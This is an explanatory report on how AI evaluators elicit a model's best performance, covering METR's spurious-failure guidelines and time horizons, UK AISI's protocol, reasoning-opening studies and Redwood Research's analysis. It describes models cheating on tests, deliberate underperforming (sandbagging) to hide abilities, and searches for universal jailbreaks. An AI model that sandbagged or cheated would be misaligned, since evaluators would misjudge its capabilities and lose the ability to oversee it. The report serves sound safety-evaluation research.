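1. Train the model to follow instructions and use tools, and give it the best harness available. At a minimum, it must be able to write out its reasoning, use a command line and manage tasks too long for its context. If there are several versions of the model or harness, use the one that performs best.
2. Run the model on a set of development tasks and identify the main causes of failure. Fix the spurious ones, and try to reduce the others with training or a better harness.
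3. Stop when no spurious failures remain and the team has dealt with every major cause of failure. If new causes keep appearing, it is enough to have dealt with the five most important.
4. Run the model on separate test tasks. For each spurious failure, fix the problem and run the task again, correct the mistake and continue from there, or simply count the run as a success. Leave real failures as they are.
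5. Look for warning signs. A much higher score on the development tasks suggests that the set-up fits them too closely. Scores of 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 on the same task suggest that the task is ambiguous or rewards a lucky guess.
6. Apply the whole procedure to a familiar model, such as GPT-4, and check that the result is reasonable.
7. Explain every imperfect test run in a report, and declare that the team knows of no easy way to improve the score dramatically. Ideally, another team then tries to do so.

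The fourth step raises the score. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 test tasks, for a raw score of 40%, and that 45 of its failures are real and 15 are spurious. Counting the spurious failures as successes gives 55%, which is probably too high. If the model would solve those 15 tasks as often as the other 85, running them again would give about 47%. In a safety test, overestimating a model's capability is usually less harmful than underestimating it.

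METR's treatment of hints resembles the earlier test for whether a prompt supplies a method or part of the answer. Evaluators may add facts or advice that would help on tasks in general, such as today's date or how the tools work. If the model needs a hint that applies to only one task, METR counts the failure as real. When a model quits with most of its budget unused, as Claude did in its first attempts on AES, METR treats the failure as spurious. Dropping a particular approach too early counts as a real failure because it involves a tradeoff. A model that never drops an approach can waste its whole budget on a hopeless one.

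The stopping rule is based on causes of failure rather than hours worked or prompts tried, so two teams could satisfy it after very different amounts of effort. METR described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way.

### Current practice at METR and the UK institute

METR's best-known measurement is now the time horizon. For each task, METR estimates how long a human expert needs. It then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures, which can be written as

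$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $t$ is the human time, $\beta$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. With $h = 2$ hours and $\beta = 1$, the model has an 80% chance on a half-hour task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour one.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a procedure that keeps the core of the 2024 guidelines. Staff first use a small set of development tasks to choose a harness and fix spurious failures. The harness may be a simple research tool or a commercial product such as Claude Code. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger test set, about 1,000 runs in all. Reviewers check whether the model cheated and whether it had enough tokens. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

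METR's time horizon is only partly an upper estimate, because METR looks for a good set-up but then measures the model's average success in it. A GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes failed every attempt at around a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It might solve some of those with a better harness.

Evaluators also have to consider whether a model is underperforming on purpose. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning in tests before its release and judged deliberate underperformance unlikely. The review also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. That confidence depends partly on those answers being accurate and on the written reasoning reflecting what the model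 was doing.

*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, describes how to compare ways of eliciting performance. Under the protocol, researchers choose a suitable baseline, decide on the type of analysis, and run a pilot study before the main experiment. They keep test material from leaking into development. They also fix major failures, check that the model uses its tools properly, and try to test every prompting technique that might help. All researchers report their results in the same format, including results from techniques that failed. These records partly solve the problem of some searches for a model's best performance being more thorough than others.

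UK AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as using five to twenty times the training compute would have. It also considers who would be doing the elicitation. A criminal with little technical skill or money might never build a harness that coordinates many copies of a model, so the upper estimate of what the model can do is lower for that person than for a well-funded group.

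Developers' reports have begun to include more information about effort. OpenAI plots GPT-5.6's performance at different levels of reasoning effort instead of giving one score. If the curve is still rising at the highest level, more reasoning would probably improve performance further, but the curve cannot show the effect of a different prompt or harness. The company also reports using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100 chip to search automatically for "universal jailbreaks", prompts that get past a model's safeguards on many kinds of request. Knowing how much computing time a search used helps readers judge how much evidence it provides if it fails.

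### Running out of hard tasks

Even thorough elicitation gives no upper estimate if the model solves nearly every task. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) notes that most tasks behind the original time horizons took people eight hours or less. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. With too few tasks that the model usually fails, many curves of success rate against task length fit the results, and they cross 50% at very different lengths. By May 2026, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

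Longer tasks are expensive to make. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars, not counting task design.

METR released new measurements in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities models need for AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new test suite includes tasks that would take people far longer than the original tasks, and some abilities are still improving exponentially. METR also added tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's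 staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Spurious failures are harder to tell from real ones on such tasks. A crashed program leaves an error message, but a useless evaluation design could result from poor judgement or from a prompt that left out what METR finds useful. Searching for a better prompt is also slow when an expert has to read every result.

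The time humans take on each task is another source of uncertainty. METR usually averages the times of the people who succeeded and treats the result as exact. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reanalysed the data and found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The speed of progress is therefore better established than the level any one model has reached, but safety rules that apply from a certain level depend on the latter.

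### Two words that did the work of training

METR's guidelines include further training as well as prompting, since prompting alone may not bring out an ability. *The Elicitation Game* reports that, in tests on models with deliberately hidden skills, fine-tuning recovered those skills more reliably than prompting. For ordinary reasoning, though, a very small intervention can sometimes work as well as training.

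In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) studied base models, which have had no post-training. They wrote the first two tokens of each answer and let the model continue. For Olmo-3-7B, these were a full stop with two line breaks, followed by "Okay". With these tokens, the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from 42% to 78%. A version of the same model trained with reinforcement learning scored 75%. Ariel and colleagues had also written the start of the model's reply, but to prevent reasoning.

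Wang and colleagues found the opening without using any correct answers. They took 20 openings the model was already likely to produce and, with each one, sampled 16 answers to each of 30 problems. They kept the opening whose answers agreed with each other most. On Olmo, that opening came within 1.1 points of the best of 500 openings they tested.

A model's accuracy on a problem $x$ is an average over the openings $c$ it might produce:

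$$\text{accuracy}(x) = \sum_c P(c \mid x)\, A(x, c),$$

where $A(x, c)$ is its accuracy after opening $c$. Training can make good openings more likely, or it can improve what the model writes after them. In these experiments it mostly did the first. Reinforcement learning raised the probability of the chosen opening from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo and from 0.04 to 0.58 in Qwen3-14B. After the first two tokens, the trained and untrained models made similar predictions when given the same text.

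In a late stage of Olmo's pretraining, 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples began with "Okay". Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout that data and repeated the stage on a smaller scale. Starting an answer with "Chicken" then gave 37.2% accuracy, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited data. That second model responded to one problem by inventing another about chicken nuggets. Wang and colleagues also replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose". The instruction "Think duck duck goose" then gave 17% accuracy, and "Think step by step" gave 15%.

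This is unusually direct evidence that a prompt works by indicating what kind of document the model is continuing. The meaning of the words was not necessary for the effect. Longer answers do not explain the gain either, since some other openings produced answers twice as long but scored worse than no fixed opening.

The result may not extend to all models. Wang and colleagues found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B, perhaps because its training data had fewer examples of reasoning with a standard beginning. They also studied reinforcement learning applied directly to base models, but commercial models go through several stages of post-training that may add more.

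### What reinforcement learning adds on hard problems

In another study from October 2026, *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues found a much smaller effect from the opening. They used 120 problems from the AIME, a difficult American school competition, to compare the small base model Qwen3-4B with a version they had trained by reinforcement learning.

They also combined the two models. Both models read the same partial answer, and when their most likely next tokens differed, the trained model's token went into the answer. Otherwise, the base model continued as usual. The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens.

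| Condition | Correct per attempt | Solved at least once in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| Base model with about 4% of tokens from the trained model | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 40.0% |

Starting the base model's answer with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35% of the gain from training. Taking 4% of the tokens from the trained model recovered about 90%. The trained model writes "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer, so Zhang and colleagues tried a rule that inserted "Wait" at points where the two models often disagree. Accuracy fell to 4.5%, apparently because the trained model had learned when to stop and check, which a fixed rule could not reproduce.

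The two studies differ on how much an opening can improve a model's performance. The difficulty of the problems does not fully explain this, because Wang and colleagues' opening brought Qwen3-14B up to the level of its trained version even on AIME problems from 2024. Zhang and colleagues used a smaller model and allowed about 8,000 tokens per answer, compared with about 32,000 in Wang and colleagues' study. They also copied the trained model's first word instead of searching for the best opening.

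To see what mattered on the hardest problems, Zhang and colleagues looked at 19 that the base model failed in all 16 attempts but the combined method solved at least once. Three-quarters of the borrowed tokens in the successful answers were ordinary changes of wording, and fewer than 3% were openings or words of hesitation such as "Wait". In one of these answers, a borrowed "Wait" just after a total led to a check for double counting. Adding a short phrase to a prompt seems unlikely to replace thousands of small choices like these.

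A base model that fails a problem 16 times may still be able to solve it. If it has a 5% chance per attempt, it will fail 16 times in a row 44% of the time. Zhang and colleagues therefore allowed up to 256 attempts. The base model then solved 61.6% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%, so the advantage from training disappeared. The combined method solved 67.5%, but its lead over the base model could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these results do not show that training created solutions the base model could never have produced.

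### New abilities or greater reliability

The disappearing advantage is the main evidence for the disputed claim that current reinforcement learning mostly helps a model find solutions it could already reach. Yue and colleagues reported the same pattern in 2025 and drew that conclusion. A problem that a base model solves in only 0.5% of attempts looks impossible in an ordinary test, but the model has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. As further support, Wang and colleagues cite the finding that even randomly assigned rewards improve reasoning in some models. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the improvement must come from abilities the model already had.

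Others argue that training can create abilities. Zhang and colleagues cite two 2025 papers on this. *ProRL* reports that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what models can solve, and *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* reports that models learn new skills by combining old ones. The October 2026 experiments do not rule this out, because the Olmo and Qwen training runs were short and simple by commercial standards. A single helpful opening also explains the Llama results less well. Reinforcement learning raised Llama-3.2-3B's score on MATH-500 from 46% to 59%, although Wang and colleagues had found no opening that helped a larger Llama model.

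Part of the disagreement is about the word "ability". If any chance of success above zero counts as an ability, training can hardly ever create one, because a model that samples its tokens has some tiny chance of writing almost anything. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* requires the chance of success to exceed a threshold, and by that standard, training that raises it from 0.5% to 50% creates an ability.

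How much reliability matters depends on the task. Someone who can make hundreds of attempts and check each result may do nearly as well with the base model. But when many steps must all succeed the first time, the more reliable model is far more likely to finish, so a safety evaluator should take the gain in reliability seriously.

### When a failed search is good evidence

How strongly a failed search counts against an ability depends on $d$, the chance that the search would have succeeded if the ability were there:

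$$\frac{P(\text{able} \mid \text{failed search})}{P(\text{unable} \mid \text{failed search})} = \frac{P(\text{able})}{P(\text{unable})} \times (1 - d).$$

Suppose an evaluator starts with a 50% chance that a model has an ability, and let $d$ be the chance that a search would find the ability if the model has it. If the search fails, the chance that the model has the ability falls to 9% when $d = 0.9$, but only to 41% when $d = 0.3$, so the second search has hardly helped. METR suggests that a second team try to beat the first team's score, which is a way to find out whether $d$ was high.

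*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, analyses what would make a search for a model's best performance convincing. It distinguishes two dangers: people may get more out of the model than the testers did, or the model may do more in real use than it did in the test.

For the first danger, evaluators compare the testers with the people they stand in for. Redwood gives the example of a team of 100 full-time contractors, which probably has more people and more skill than all the terrorists who work alone. The same team could not match everyone who might download an open model. Techniques also improve, so the result holds only for a while and evaluators need to repeat the test. The developer can respond to a worrying new result if the model is still on its servers, but it cannot take back weights that people have already downloaded.

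The second danger, that the model performs below its ability, is harder to rule out. It might avoid harmful tasks, imitate a mediocre human, or deliberately underperform (sandbagging). Evaluators who rely on prompts usually use a version of the model trained to help with any request. They have to argue that this training removed most such behaviour and that the rest is unlikely. The training would probably have revealed and removed a general aversion to harm, but it might not have revealed sandbagging on just one important test.

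Fine-tuning the model on the ability in question gives a stronger argument only if the model also underperforms on the training tasks, the training penalises it for doing so, and the penalty changes its behaviour. Redwood gives an example with ten dangerous tasks, five for training and five for testing, where one of the test tasks is to collude with another model. If the model underperforms only on collusion, fine-tuning it on the five training tasks may not change that behaviour.

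The training may also fail to reward the best performance. Human judges may not recognise work better than their own, and a model trained to imitate people may learn a worse method than the one that suits it. On one set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did. An agent trained to copy the experts might lose that advantage.

Redwood also points out that a model would have difficulty hiding an ability. If it underperforms on a few tasks, the unusual gap in its results may attract attention. If it underperforms on many, ordinary training is more likely to correct it. The gap is easiest to notice when evaluators know what results to expect, which they often don't for new or unusual abilities. Redwood thought the models of the time were probably not capable of such targeted sandbagging, but models have improved so much since then that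 this judgement needs new evidence.

On this analysis, the failure of a few prompts is very weak evidence that a model with public weights lacks a capability. Failure after extensive fine-tuning is much stronger evidence, provided that there are many similar training tasks that a computer can score.

### How large a gap remains

Researchers disagree about how many abilities current models have that nobody has yet elicited. Those who expect many note that users discovered much of what GPT-3 could do only after its release, and that companies now move on to the next model long before anyone has explored the last one. In three years, people will probably know better ways to use today's models, even if nobody can describe them now. If so, a model may cross a safety threshold well before a test detects it.

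Sceptics reply that reinforcement learning now produces much of the improvement that clever prompts used to produce, at least on the kinds of task used in training. They also argue that evaluators who spend months improving a harness often gain less than they would by waiting for a better model. If time horizons double every four months, as Newsroom America reports for METR's original measurements, they grow by a factor of about 2.8 in six months, which few harnesses could match.

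Recent evidence suggests that the effect of prompts and harnesses on scores varies by task. Encouraging reasoning models to reason no longer helps them on multiple-choice questions, but changing the harness greatly raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. Large gaps between measured and best performance seem more likely in long projects, where a model has many chances to lose information or give up.

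The gap could also grow. Current elicitation methods may become less effective as models become more capable, and evaluators might not notice if the decline were gradual.

One proposal for limiting the uncertainty is to assume that a model could do work that is hard to score as well as it does work that a computer can check. This assumption is cautious, because developers have trained models much more heavily on checkable tasks, but it may greatly overestimate what models can do. For METR's judgement tasks, it would mean assuming that models can design evaluations as well as they write code, yet METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed useful.
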